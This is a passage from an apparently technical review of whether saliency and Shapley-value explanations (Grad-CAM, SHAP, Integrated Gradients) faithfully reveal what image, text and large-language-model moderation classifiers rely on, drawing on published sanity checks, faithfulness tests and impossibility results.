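The paper's two crowdworker studies used Guided Grad-CAM, not the plain heatmap. In the study described earlier, 43 workers tried to identify which kind of object an explanation represented. In the other, 54 workers compared explanations from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16 for photographs that both networks had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 (AlexNet clearly better) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly better).

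The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone, so most of the preference for VGG-16 appeared without Grad-CAM. Neither study examined whether the highlighted pixels had affected the classifier's score, so both are evidence about how people read the pictures, not about faithfulness.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that needs no reference map. If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, in 17 stages from the output layer downwards, and compared the heatmaps at each stage with the original. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared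 their heatmaps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

Grad-CAM passed both tests because its heatmaps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their pictures stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized. Those pictures resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network.

Grad-CAM passed the test, but by one measure of image similarity, the structural similarity index (SSIM), its heatmaps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. The test also cannot detect the averaging problem, because an average of the gradients still depends on the learned weights. The heatmap therefore changes when the weights do, even if it highlights the wrong cell.

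Later papers questioned the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the result depends on the task. Given a picture of a single handwritten digit, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of the digit, because there is nothing else to highlight. They designed tasks in which the relevant region was known, such as pairs of small photographs where only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks, although they did not test Guided Grad-CAM. They concluded that passing may be too weak a requirement for choosing between methods.

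Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two more problems with the test. First, pure noise gets an excellent result on SSIM, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Second, randomising the upper layers can leave much of a network's behaviour intact. In a ResNet-34, the category scores before and after randomising a layer remained correlated, because some connections carry information around each block of layers. A faithful heatmap should then stay partly the same, but the test penalises it for this.

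They also found that guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients when they hid parts of the image and measured the effect on the score, the reverse of the ranking from randomisation. These findings may not apply to text, because Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) report in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that conclusions from images do not transfer directly.

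### Tests from 2026

Many recent evaluations change the image without changing the network. In a deletion test, a program removes pixels from brightest to dimmest in the heatmap and tracks the classifier's score. A low average score means the important pixels were removed early. An insertion test starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high average is better.

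Grad-CAM's advantage over a random ordering of pixels varies widely between classifiers. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026), Grad-CAM's deletion score (lower is better) was 0.081, compared with 0.211 for random order. In *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), which identifies trees from photographs of their bark, Grad-CAM scored 0.298 and random order scored 0.342. For the plant disease classifier in *AgroVisNet* (2026), Grad-CAM's insertion score (higher is better) was about 0.93, compared with 0.902 for random order.

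*BarkNet-Lite* attributes its small margin to bark's texture, which provides evidence all over the trunk. When almost any patch is informative, no ordering of the patches can do much better than chance. By the same logic, a Grad-CAM heatmap is likely to be more informative about a hate group's emblem, which occupies one spot, than about gore that fills the whole frame.

Methods that search for important regions by masking can do much better on these tests. *PhaseWin* (2026) reports an insertion score of 0.076 for Grad-CAM on an object detection task and 0.216 for its own search method, which needed about 2,160 runs of the model per image. The comparison favours the search method, which selects regions by much the same procedure the test uses to score them. Even so, Grad-CAM's ranking of regions was probably far from the best available.

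*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a test of a network trained to rely on an artificial marker. The network classified 98% of the marked test images correctly, but only 63% of the unmarked ones. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the marker in every marked image. It also fell on the same spot in 92% of the unmarked images.

The textbook presents this as a strength of Grad-CAM, because the heatmaps exposed the shortcut even when its trigger was absent. This helps a developer looking for faults in the network, but it could mislead someone who wants to know why a particular photograph was removed. If the march classifier relied on a watermark, its heatmap might highlight the corner of a photograph that has no watermark.

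A heatmap can also be reasonably faithful and still miss the object that should matter. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) tested three networks on 1,345 mammogram views that contained a cancer. For Grad-CAM and two other methods, removing pixels from the heatmap's brightest to its dimmest lowered the network's score more than removing them in the reverse order in 94% to 99% of views. But Grad-CAM's brightest point was on the cancer or within 5 millimetres of it in only 58% of views of less dense breasts and 44% of views of dense ones.

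These results are compatible if the networks often relied on other tissue. To check, Jaheen filled in the area around each cancer with surrounding tissue and compared the drop in score with the average drop from filling in up to five areas of the same shape elsewhere. The cancer affected the score less in dense breasts, so the classifiers were partly at fault. The test behind the 94% to 99% figure is easy to pass, however, because a heatmap only has to do better than the same heatmap in reverse order.

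None of these tests used a moderation classifier, and their numbers cannot be combined into a single rating for Grad-CAM. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers on this family of methods and found that researchers often measure faithfulness with different protocols. It also points out that a gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a small change, which is not necessarily how much a region contributed. Removing the region is a large change, and its effect has to be measured directly.

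### Hiding the highlighted regions

In *Image Safeguarding*, Bethany, Wherry and colleagues (2024) applied masking to moderation. They wanted to blur only the unsafe parts of an image, so that moderators and investigators could examine the rest. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers for sexually explicit, cyberbullying and self-harm images. Their program divides an image into regions, ranks them by average attribution, and hides the top region, then the top two, and so on until the classifier changes its decision. If hiding ten regions does not change the decision, the attempt counts as a failure.

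The main version ranks regions with FullGrad, which adds up gradients from every layer. Grad-CAM did almost as well in tests on 585 images. Ranking regions with Grad-CAM changed the decision for 90.6% of the sexually explicit images, 79.5% of the cyberbullying images and 72.8% of the self-harm images. FullGrad was better only on cyberbullying, at 82.0%.

The way the program divided the image mattered far more. With FullGrad supplying the attributions, the success rates were:

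| Segmentation method | Sexually explicit | Cyberbullying | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASS | 90.6% | 82.0% | 72.8% |
| SLIC | 76.6% | 60.0% | 33.4% |
| Watershed | 51.2% | 50.0% | 33.1% |
| SAM | 29.5% | 50.0% | 39.5% |
| Felzenszwalb | 19.9% | 20.5% | 38.4% |

BASS, the most successful method, groups neighbouring pixels by colour and position and adapts the number of regions to the picture. Some methods may have failed because ten of their regions covered too little of the picture. On sexually explicit images, the Felzenszwalb method hid an average of 12% of the picture, compared with 35% for BASS. But SAM hid 33% and still succeeded less than a third of the time. A failed attempt may reflect badly drawn regions, even if the heatmap was accurate.

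If hiding the highlighted regions changes the decision, that is not conclusive evidence either. With Grad-CAM, the program hid about a third of the average sexually explicit or cyberbullying image and half of the average self-harm image. Hiding that much of an image might change many decisions regardless of which regions were hidden first, and Bethany and colleagues did not report a comparison with randomly chosen regions. Masking also creates images unlike those in the training data, so the score may fall because of the blur or black patch.

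Jaheen's comparison with areas of the same shape deals with part of this problem, and a platform could use it on a disputed post. Suppose the march photograph has a logit of 4 and the removal threshold is a logit of 2.94, equivalent to a probability of 0.95. Filling in the emblem with the colour of the banner lowers the logit to 1.5, while filling in five other patches of the same size, one at a time, lowers it to 3.8 on average. The drop is 2.5 for the emblem and 0.2 for an ordinary patch, and without the emblem the platform would not have removed the photograph automatically. If filling in the emblem lowered the logit no more than filling in the other patches did, the heatmap would have been wrong about the emblem, unless a second one was still visible.

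### The right place without the reason

Even when masking confirms that a region mattered, the reason it mattered can remain unknown. A nudity classifier's heatmap might highlight a person's torso because of bare skin, a reclining pose, or body features that the network associates with women, all of which appear in the same part of the image.

Grad-CAM loses the information about which patterns contributed to a cell when it adds up the weighted feature maps. Each cell of a ResNet-50 heatmap is a sum over 2,048 maps, which respond to different patterns. In one photograph, a map for bare skin might contribute 5 to a cell and a map for reclining poses might contribute 1. If the contributions were swapped in another photograph, both cells would still have the value 6 and the same brightness.

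Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a coarse heatmap can locate a cat without showing why the network chose "tiger cat". They added finer detail with Guided Grad-CAM, but that detail comes from Guided Backpropagation, which barely changed under randomisation. As with their doctor and nurse classifier, finding the reason requires evidence other than the heatmap.

Masking has the same limitation, since blurring a torso removes the skin, the pose and the signs of gender together. To separate them, an investigator has to change one and keep the others. They could edit a T-shirt onto the person without changing the pose, or compare photographs of men and women in the same pose and clothing. If the score stays high after the T-shirt covers the skin, bare skin on the torso was not essential to the high score. Such edits can alter the lighting or the outline of the body, so the result is more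 reliable if it holds across many photographs.

Developers can also read the contribution of each feature map before Grad-CAM adds them up. If a few maps contribute most to the torso cells, other images that strongly activate those maps may suggest what they detect. But the maps have no labels, and a map that responds mostly to women in swimwear could be detecting skin, swimwear or women.

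## Do SHAP values show what the classifier used?

SHAP runs the classifier on masked copies of a post, so its values are based on the classifier's actual scores. But most of those copies are texts nobody would write, and each word's value is an average over many of them. SHAP can therefore calculate every value correctly and still mislead the reader about how the classifier handled the post.

### Text unlike any in the training data

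Kernel SHAP gives some of its highest weights to texts that are almost entirely masked, such as the word "stupid" with 49 mask tokens. Comments on a news site do not normally look like this. The classifier still returns a score, but it was not trained to score such texts.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a drawback of each way to fill in hidden words. The conditional version of SHAP can credit a word that the classifier ignores, as it did with "you" in "you stupid". Filling in hidden words without regard to the visible ones avoids this, which some defenders of Shapley values see as the decisive advantage, but the explanation then depends on how the classifier responds to inputs unlike those in its training data.

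Other defenders have tried to keep the conditional version and generate realistic replacements for the hidden parts. Kumar and colleagues object that this requires a second model of how the features are related, and that the result depends on which features the analyst includes. Suppose a classifier gives 1 to posts that contain both a certain slur and the name of a group, and 0 to all others. The two rarely occur together, so the average score stays close to 0 until both are visible, and the slur and the name each get a SHAP value of about 0.5. Now suppose that one emoji appears in every post with the slur and in no others. If the analyst counts the emoji as a third feature, the value for the group's name rises to 0.67, while the slur and the emoji get 0.17 each, even though the classifier's scores have not changed.

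A dishonest developer could exploit the unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers built models that discriminated on real data but not on the artificial samples that Kernel SHAP uses, so the explanations made the models look fair. This would be easy with text, because real posts do not contain mask tokens. A classifier could penalise the word "Muslim" in every real comment and ignore it whenever a mask token is present. An auditor can guard against this by replacing words with other ordinary words instead of mask tokens, as Hartmann and colleagues did with "gay" and its majority counterpart.

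Another problem is the choice of baseline, which here is a fully masked text. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, that it is unclear how to choose one. Kumar and colleagues point out that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and SHAP implicitly uses the baseline as the alternative. A user whose comment scored 0.98 probably doesn't want to know why it scored higher than a row of mask tokens. It would be more useful to compare the comment with a version that the platform would have left up.

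### Too few runs

The number of masked copies also limits accuracy. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, used Kernel SHAP on a classifier that reads European human rights cases of up to 512 tokens. To limit computation, they used 128 masked copies per case. Kernel SHAP therefore had to estimate up to 512 values from 128 copies, and many different sets of values fit so few copies equally well. They repeated their analysis with Integrated Gradients to make sure that the small number of copies had not produced their results.

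Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the SHAP software's output with exact Shapley values on classifiers small enough for an exact calculation. The software's values essentially never matched the exact ones, and it almost never ranked the features in the same order. The mismatch may be due partly to different assumptions as well as noise, because the exact calculation treated all combinations of inputs as equally likely, whereas the software fills in hidden values from background data the user supplies.

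Repeating the explanation with another random seed shows how much the values vary because of sampling noise. More runs reduce this noise, but they don't fix problems caused by strange masked texts or a badly chosen baseline.

### One number for a joint effect

In "you not stupid", "not" affects the classifier's score only when "stupid" is also present, yet SHAP gives the two words separate values of −0.267 and +0.383. Added to the base value of 0.1, the SHAP values for all the words give the score of the full comment, but the same sum can be wrong for part of the comment. For "not" alone it gives −0.17, which is not a possible probability, while the classifier's actual score is 0.1.

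Two words can also be redundant. Suppose the comment "stupid idiot" scores 0.9 with either insult or both, and 0.1 with neither. SHAP gives each word +0.4, but deleting one of them leaves the score at 0.9. The SHAP values would be the same for a classifier in which each insult adds 0.4 independently, but there deleting one would lower the score to 0.5.

Christoph Molnar recommends Shapley values as easy to interpret and theoretically well-founded, but in a post quoted by *What I Read* (2025), he concedes that they "struggle to capture the interplay between features". Kumar and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of zero. Shapley values divide the product equally among the inputs, however large or small each one is. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each input gets 0.5.

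The equal values divide the credit fairly, since setting either input to its average would bring the result to zero. But they would mislead anyone deciding which input to change, because raising the larger input by 1 adds only 0.1 to the result, while raising the smaller one by 1 adds 10. The same research group later tried to quantify such limits in *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2020).

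### Can an irrelevant word get credit?

Huang and Marques-Silva raise a more basic objection, which would apply even if the software computed Shapley values exactly. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the outcome, whatever values the other features take. They found classifiers in which irrelevant features get non-zero Shapley values and relevant ones get zero.

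One of their small logical formulas can be read as a moderation rule. If a comment contains quotation marks, the classifier flags it only when it also contains an endorsement, such as "I agree". If it has no quotation marks, the classifier flags it when it contains a slur. The classifier therefore does not flag a comment that quotes a slur without endorsing it. Its output for that comment is 0, compared with an average of 0.5 over all eight possible combinations of quotation marks, endorsement and slur.

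| Feature | In the comment? | Relevant? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | Yes | Yes | −0.25 |
| Endorsement | No | Yes | −0.375 |
| Slur | Yes | No | +0.125 |

The quotation marks and the missing endorsement guarantee that the comment stays up, so the slur makes no difference to the outcome. The slur still gets a positive SHAP value because it would have mattered in a comment without quotation marks.

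*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives an example of the opposite case. In one version, a model has two inputs that can be 0 or 1. Whenever the first input is 1, the output is 1. Otherwise, the output is −0.5 if the second input is 0 and 1.5 if it is 1. When both inputs are 1, the first guarantees the output by itself, yet its SHAP value is 0 and the second input's is 0.25. These values average over all possible inputs. With a fixed baseline of two zeros, which is closer to what the software does for text, the values become 0.5 and 1, so the input that guarantees the output still ranks second.

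*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), from the same group of critics, rejects the obvious reply that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. The critics cannot see what meaning the values could have that would not mislead people. They also quote an influential earlier justification of the method, under which a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

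The answer depends on what "influence" means here. A feature is guaranteed a Shapley value of zero if it changes nothing in any combination, but the slur in the example changes the output in some combinations. A developer could therefore correctly infer from the +0.125 that the classifier reacts to slurs, but a user would be wrong to read it as a reason for this particular decision.

The critics have also narrowed their objection. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole concept fundamentally flawed and suggested that some sets of features should not count as coalitions. By 2025, Marques-Silva and colleagues blamed the value function rather than Shapley's rule, and proposed replacing the usual function, based on average scores, with one derived from logic. According to *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, this change avoids all the known failures. The group still holds that SHAP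 in its usual form lacks rigour, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reviews logic-based methods as the alternative.

The counterexamples are valid, but they come from small artificial models, so they do not show how often a transformer's decisive words get SHAP values near zero. Relevance would also be hard to establish for a real comment, because someone would have to prove that no replacement of the other words could change the outcome.

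The critics' case has also had a mixed reception. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) says that NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the original SHAP paper, did not accept it, and encourages readers to read the public reviews.

### The impossibility theorems

Two classifiers can have identical SHAP values for a comment and still react differently to the same edit. In the table below, classifier A is the one from the three-word example, and classifier B is new.

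| Visible words | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| you | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| not | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| stupid | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| you, not | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| you, stupid | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| not, stupid | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| you, not, stupid | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each of the three words has the same SHAP value in both classifiers, including −0.267 for "not". But deleting "not" raises A's score from 0.3 to 0.9 and leaves B's at 0.3. The SHAP values therefore can't show which classifier scored the comment.

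In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind that applies to every complete and linear attribution method. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A method is linear if, when a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the value it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

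The theorem is about inferring how the output changes when one input moves a little and the others stay fixed. A loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help, and a developer whether a watermark affects the score at all. Suppose someone uses a rule to answer the developer's question from the attributions. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of detecting an effect when there is one, and its specificity is its chance of reporting no effect when there is none. Bilodeau and colleagues take both figures from the model on which the rule does worst. They prove that

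specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the two can never add up to more than 1. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each. A rule that is sure to detect an effect at least 80% of the time can guarantee a correct "no effect" at most 20% of the time.

The proof uses the fact that the attributions depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the input. Changing the model's behaviour away from the input can give the attribution any chosen value, even if the behaviour near the input stays exactly the same. The proof therefore applies only to model families flexible enough to allow such changes, including neural networks of moderate size. SHAP gives the right answer for a filter that adds a fixed weight for each word.

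The theorem as stated assumes inputs that vary continuously, such as pixel values. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to inputs with a fixed list of possible values, if the list has more than a few. A word that is either visible or masked has only two possible values, so the theorem does not directly cover deletion, although the two classifiers above show the same ambiguity.

The theorem is about what attributions guarantee, so it does not imply that SHAP is wrong about a particular post, or even about most posts. If all real classifiers behaved like A, a reader who took −0.267 to mean that "not" was holding the score down would always be right. But a reader can't be sure from the values alone that the classifier behaves like A.

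Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at typical cases. For one simple family of curves, they proved that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance at answering either the applicant's question or the developer's. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat chance by much on the images. None of the experiments used text.

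Repeated runs of the model can answer such questions because they measure the change itself. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a ten-pixel watermark's effect on a model more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if the model's output cannot change too abruptly. Testing whether deleting one word would bring a comment below the threshold takes one extra run. SHAP is still useful for choosing which words in a long comment to test this way.

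### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers use two standard tests to check whether the words with the highest attributions mattered to a text classifier. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the classifier's score when those words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. A large drop in the first test or a small drop in the second is evidence that the words mattered.

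Suppose "Honestly, you are stupid" scores 0.90, and an explanation ranks "stupid" highest. Without "stupid", the comment scores 0.25, so comprehensiveness is 0.65. The word "stupid" alone scores 0.60, so sufficiency is 0.30. A worse explanation might rank "honestly" highest. If the comment scores 0.88 without "honestly" and that word alone scores 0.15, comprehensiveness is 0.02 and sufficiency is 0.75.

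Both tests alter the text, so they share SHAP's masking problem. If the tester replaces "stupid" with a mask token instead of deleting it, the score might fall only to 0.55, since a classifier trained to guess hidden words may predict an insult after "you are". Comprehensiveness would then be 0.35, even though the explanation and the decision are the same. The problem is worse for sufficiency, which hides nearly the whole comment. If the test uses the same placeholder as SHAP, it also favors SHAP over methods that work without masking. In the "stupid idiot" example, removing the top word doesn't change the score, so comprehensiveness would be zero although the classifier responds to both insults.

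El Kacemi and colleagues' results show that the numbers can be hard to interpret. They kept the top tokens of each case and replaced the rest with mask tokens. The predicted probabilities changed by 0.129 on average with 1% of the tokens left, about five in a full-length text, and by 0.128 with 10% left. For Integrated Gradients, the changes were 0.128 and 0.124. Keeping ten times as many tokens made almost no difference, so the test can hardly distinguish good explanations from bad ones. This may be because most articles of the convention are not at issue in most cases, so their probabilities are low with or without the text. Keeping the same number of random tokens would have been a useful comparison.

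Their study tested whether training meant to reduce stereotypes also changes the explanations, and found that it does. With 5% of the tokens left, the average change for SHAP grew from 0.128 to 0.170. This is a clear decline in sufficiency, and sufficiency fell in all five training runs. Differences in the predictions by gender and ethnicity did not shrink consistently, so a platform that retrains its classifier to treat groups more equally should measure the outcomes for each group directly. The decline in sufficiency could mean that the top tokens had become less important or that the new model reacted more strongly to mask tokens. The researchers leave that question to tests that do not use masking.

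### When SHAP and Integrated Gradients disagree

Two complete methods can divide the same score differently. Take a model that multiplies one input by the square of another, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. The output is 1. SHAP switches each input fully on or off, and because the output is 0 unless both are on, it gives each 0.5. Integrated Gradients raises both inputs gradually and adds up the gradients, which gives the first input 0.33 and the squared one 0.67. Neither division is a mistake. In a text classifier, Integrated Gradients usually moves through lists of numbers between a blank and a word. These correspond to no actual word, so this method also relies on unrealistic inputs.

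In the comments that Dhara and Sheth examined, Integrated Gradients assigned importance to more of the sentence than SHAP did. They suggest that it captures more context but is harder to read. The scores they print for it are not reassuring, because in a comment that the classifier correctly classified as harmless, with a probability of 0.997, it gave the highest values to "away", "war" and "to", and the fragment "http" was also in the top eight.

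The SHAP examples use two other comments, so the printed examples do not show how the two methods divide the same score. The wider spread also does not prove that the classifier used context, because noise would spread the attribution too. Deleting the top three words of each explanation and comparing the drops in the score would have shown which method came closer to identifying what the classifier used.

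### Agreement with human highlights

Researchers often compare an explanation with words that people marked, instead of testing it on the classifier. HateXplain, one of the datasets that Hartmann and colleagues used, was the first hate speech dataset to include such marks. It contains about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. Researchers call these highlights rationales.

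Agreement with rationales measures plausibility. The annotators never saw the classifier, so their highlights contain no information about how it works. A classifier that flags every post containing the word "Jews" could do well on this measure, because a person who marks an antisemitic sentence may well highlight that word. The heatmap would look right on hateful posts, but the classifier would also flag a harmless sentence about Jews praying at a synagogue.

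The annotators also disagreed with one another. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement and is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.42 for HateXplain's labels and 0.49 for its highlights. In a Portuguese collection of comments about politicians, which two experts annotated, the figures were 0.75 and 0.62.

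The usual practice is to keep the words that most annotators marked. Suppose three people read "you people are vermin". One highlights "vermin", another "people are vermin" and the third "you people". The majority version keeps "people" and "vermin", a combination that none of them chose. Muscato and colleagues also tried keeping every word that anyone had marked, and giving each word a weight, here 1/3 for "you" and "are" and 2/3 for "people" and "vermin". They trained classifiers to match the different versions, and the weighted ones generally led to better results for both labels and explanations.

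Their results also show that more plausible explanations can score lower on faithfulness, though these explanations were the models' attention weights, not SHAP values. Of the ten HateXplain models in their main comparison, the one whose explanations best matched the human highlights had the lowest comprehensiveness (0.386), and the one with the worst match had the second highest (0.578). Comprehensiveness is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and these scores come from a version that takes the size of each weight into account.

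Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, applied SHAP to HateXplain and tested whether its agreement with the words annotators highlighted depends on whom a post is about. They measured agreement by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every highlighted word ranks above every other word. For a BERT classifier, it averaged 0.43 with SHAP and 0.52 with Integrated Gradients. With SHAP, agreement was highest for posts about Arabs (0.45) and lowest for posts about Jewish people (0.37). With Integrated Gradients, it was highest for posts about women (0.58) and lowest for posts about refugees (0.47). The choice of method therefore affects which group appears to get the worst explanations. The paper reports the largest gaps as 0.07 and 0.08, but the differences between its group scores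 are 0.08 and 0.11.

Talukdar and colleagues then trained a RoBERTa classifier to predict the human highlights as well as the labels, and to retain less information about the target group. Average agreement between SHAP and the highlights rose from 0.48 for an ordinary RoBERTa to 0.52, and the reported gap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. Training on the highlights would be expected to improve agreement, and the researchers warn against treating agreement as faithfulness, which they did not measure.

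Some of the differences between groups may also come from how much of each post people highlighted. A random ranking of words scores roughly the share of words highlighted, so posts with a larger share get higher scores even if the explanation is no better.

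## Do the methods still work when a large language model moderates?

A large language model can moderate from a prompt that contains the policy, the post and a question, so it doesn't have to learn the policy from thousands of labelled posts. It answers with a verdict. Researchers have adapted both SHAP and Grad-CAM to such models. Both methods need a score to explain, and a short verdict has one. If the model writes out its reasoning first, it is no longer obvious which score to explain. SHAP also needs far more computation than it does for a small classifier.

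### SHAP on the post or on the policy

Suppose the prompt asks whether a post breaks the policy and allows only "Yes" or "No". Just before answering, the model computes a logit for every token it could write next. The difference between two of them,

z = z(Yes) − z(No)

converts to a probability with the usual formula. TikTok's video system gets its probability from the same two tokens. SHAP can divide this score among the words of the post as it does for RoBERTa, while the rest of the prompt stays fixed. Most models that write text have no mask token, and they might take the library's substitute, "...", for censored swearing.

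SHAP can also keep the post fixed and mask parts of the policy. Take the post "Anyone who calls immigrants parasites should be ashamed", and a policy with a rule against dehumanising comparisons and an exception for people who quote abuse to condemn it. Suppose the model gives these probabilities of a violation:

| Visible policy text | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.3 |
| rule | 0.8 |
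| exception | 0.2 |
| rule and exception | 0.2 |

The rule gets a SHAP value of +0.25 and the exception −0.35. The base value of 0.3 shows how strongly the model rates the post as a violation with no policy in the prompt. If a post scored 0.8 with or without the rule in the prompt, citing the rule would be a poor explanation of the verdict.

*VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how a rule affects moderation verdicts by replacing the rule. Its moderation system, VModA, puts a rule into the prompt of an existing image-and-text model. The researchers gave it 300 frames from videos of school violence, all of which counted as violations. The version built on GPT-4o flagged 95% of the frames with a rule about school bullying, but 68% with a general rule about violence. For a smaller model, MiniCPM-V, the share fell from 78% to 36%. Measuring this effect took only one change to the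 prompt.

### The number of calls for a 100-token post

Each masked copy requires a full call to the model. The tokens in a 100-token post can be masked in 2^100 combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so computing exact SHAP values is impractical. The table gives the estimated time and cost of cheaper methods, based on the 1.4 seconds and $1.18 per thousand texts that Paschalides and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Sol. The estimates are for a service that returns token probabilities, which not every commercial service does.

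| Method | Calls | Time, one call after another | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one token at a time | 101 | 2 minutes | $0.12 |
| Sliding window of three tokens | 396 | 9 minutes | $0.47 |
| ProxySPEX | about 2,000 | 47 minutes | $2.36 |
| SPEX | about 20,000 | 8 hours | $23.60 |

The first two methods appear in *llmSHAP* (2025) by Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik. The sliding window calculates Shapley values for three neighbouring tokens at a time while everything else stays visible, then averages each token's values over the windows that contain it. It never masks two distant words together, so it can't measure the joint effect of a sarcastic opening and an insult 40 words later whose meaning it changes. Naudot and colleagues also prove that the values need not add up to the score.

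SPEX and ProxySPEX look for words that matter in combination. SPEX needs 20,000 calls to the language model for 100 features and combinations of up to five, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). ProxySPEX reached the same accuracy with about a tenth of the calls. It masks random sets of words, records the model's outputs and trains decision trees to predict them. It then extracts the important words and combinations from the trees without calling the language model again.

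This works because influential combinations usually contain smaller influential ones. In samples from two tasks, when a combination was among the most important, on average more than 80% of the combinations made by removing one word from it were too. In their main tests, Butler and colleagues used a × n × log₂(n) masked copies, where n is the number of features and a ranges from 2 to 8. For 100 tokens this gives between 1,329 and 5,315 calls, so a few thousand is a reasonable estimate for a post of this length.

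The ProxySPEX paper judged each explanation by how well it predicted the model's output on new masked copies of the text. ProxySPEX did about 15% to 25% better than a formula that only adds up word effects. The paper also cites earlier results in which SHAP values predicted such outputs worse than guessing the average. This test does not suit SHAP well, because its random masks usually hide about half the words, whereas SHAP gives most weight to texts with nearly all or almost none of their words hidden.

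*SurrogateSHAP* (2026) also trains decision trees as a stand-in, then uses TreeSHAP to compute the trees' Shapley values. It divides credit among the people who contributed training data to image generators, but the same steps would work for words. The values describe the trees, so any difference between the trees and the language model carries over into the explanation. The paper cites other work from 2026 that corrects for this with extra sampling. *TokenShapley* (2025) avoids random sampling by searching for similar stored text, but it traces an answer to source passages and does not explain a verdict. The amount of computation required remains a problem, and *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values to language models reading financial text, lists it as a notable limitation.

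### Verdicts that vary or follow written reasoning

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. The Shapley formula uses each combination's score several times, adding it in some places and subtracting it in others. If the software calls the model again each time, the scores may differ and not cancel, in which case the Shapley values no longer add up to the total. Storing the first answer for each combination and reusing it restores the sum, but Naudot and colleagues warn that this makes the model look more consistent than it is. Reading the logits of "Yes" and "No" directly avoids the random choice.

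Their own experiment could not use such logits because GPT-4.1 mini answered in free text. The model named a likely disease from a list of symptoms, and the score was the similarity in meaning between its answers to the masked and full prompts. This score would be risky for moderation, because "this post breaks the rule" and "this post does not break the rule" are opposite decisions in nearly the same words.

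Reasoning adds another source of variation. If x is the post, e the written reasoning and d the verdict, the probability of the verdict is

p(d | x) = Σₑ p(e | x) × p(d | e, x)

where the sum covers every text the model might write as its reasoning. One way to apply SHAP is to keep the original reasoning and mask only the post. But if the reasoning already says that the post compares immigrants to parasites, hiding "parasites" in the post may hardly change the verdict, and SHAP would give the decisive word a value near zero.

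The alternative is to let the model write new reasoning for each masked copy, several times. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 explanations per meme to measure how certain a model's verdict was after it had written an explanation. At that rate, 2,000 masked copies would require 32,000 calls, each with a longer output than a single "Yes" or "No". In their best model, the uncertainty after the explanation averaged only 0.03, where 0 means complete certainty. The final token's probability is therefore a poor measure of how close the case was.

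Naudot and colleagues suggest treating each reasoning step as a separate player. This could show which step swayed the verdict, but not which words in the post led the model to write that step.

### Harm in the combination of picture and text

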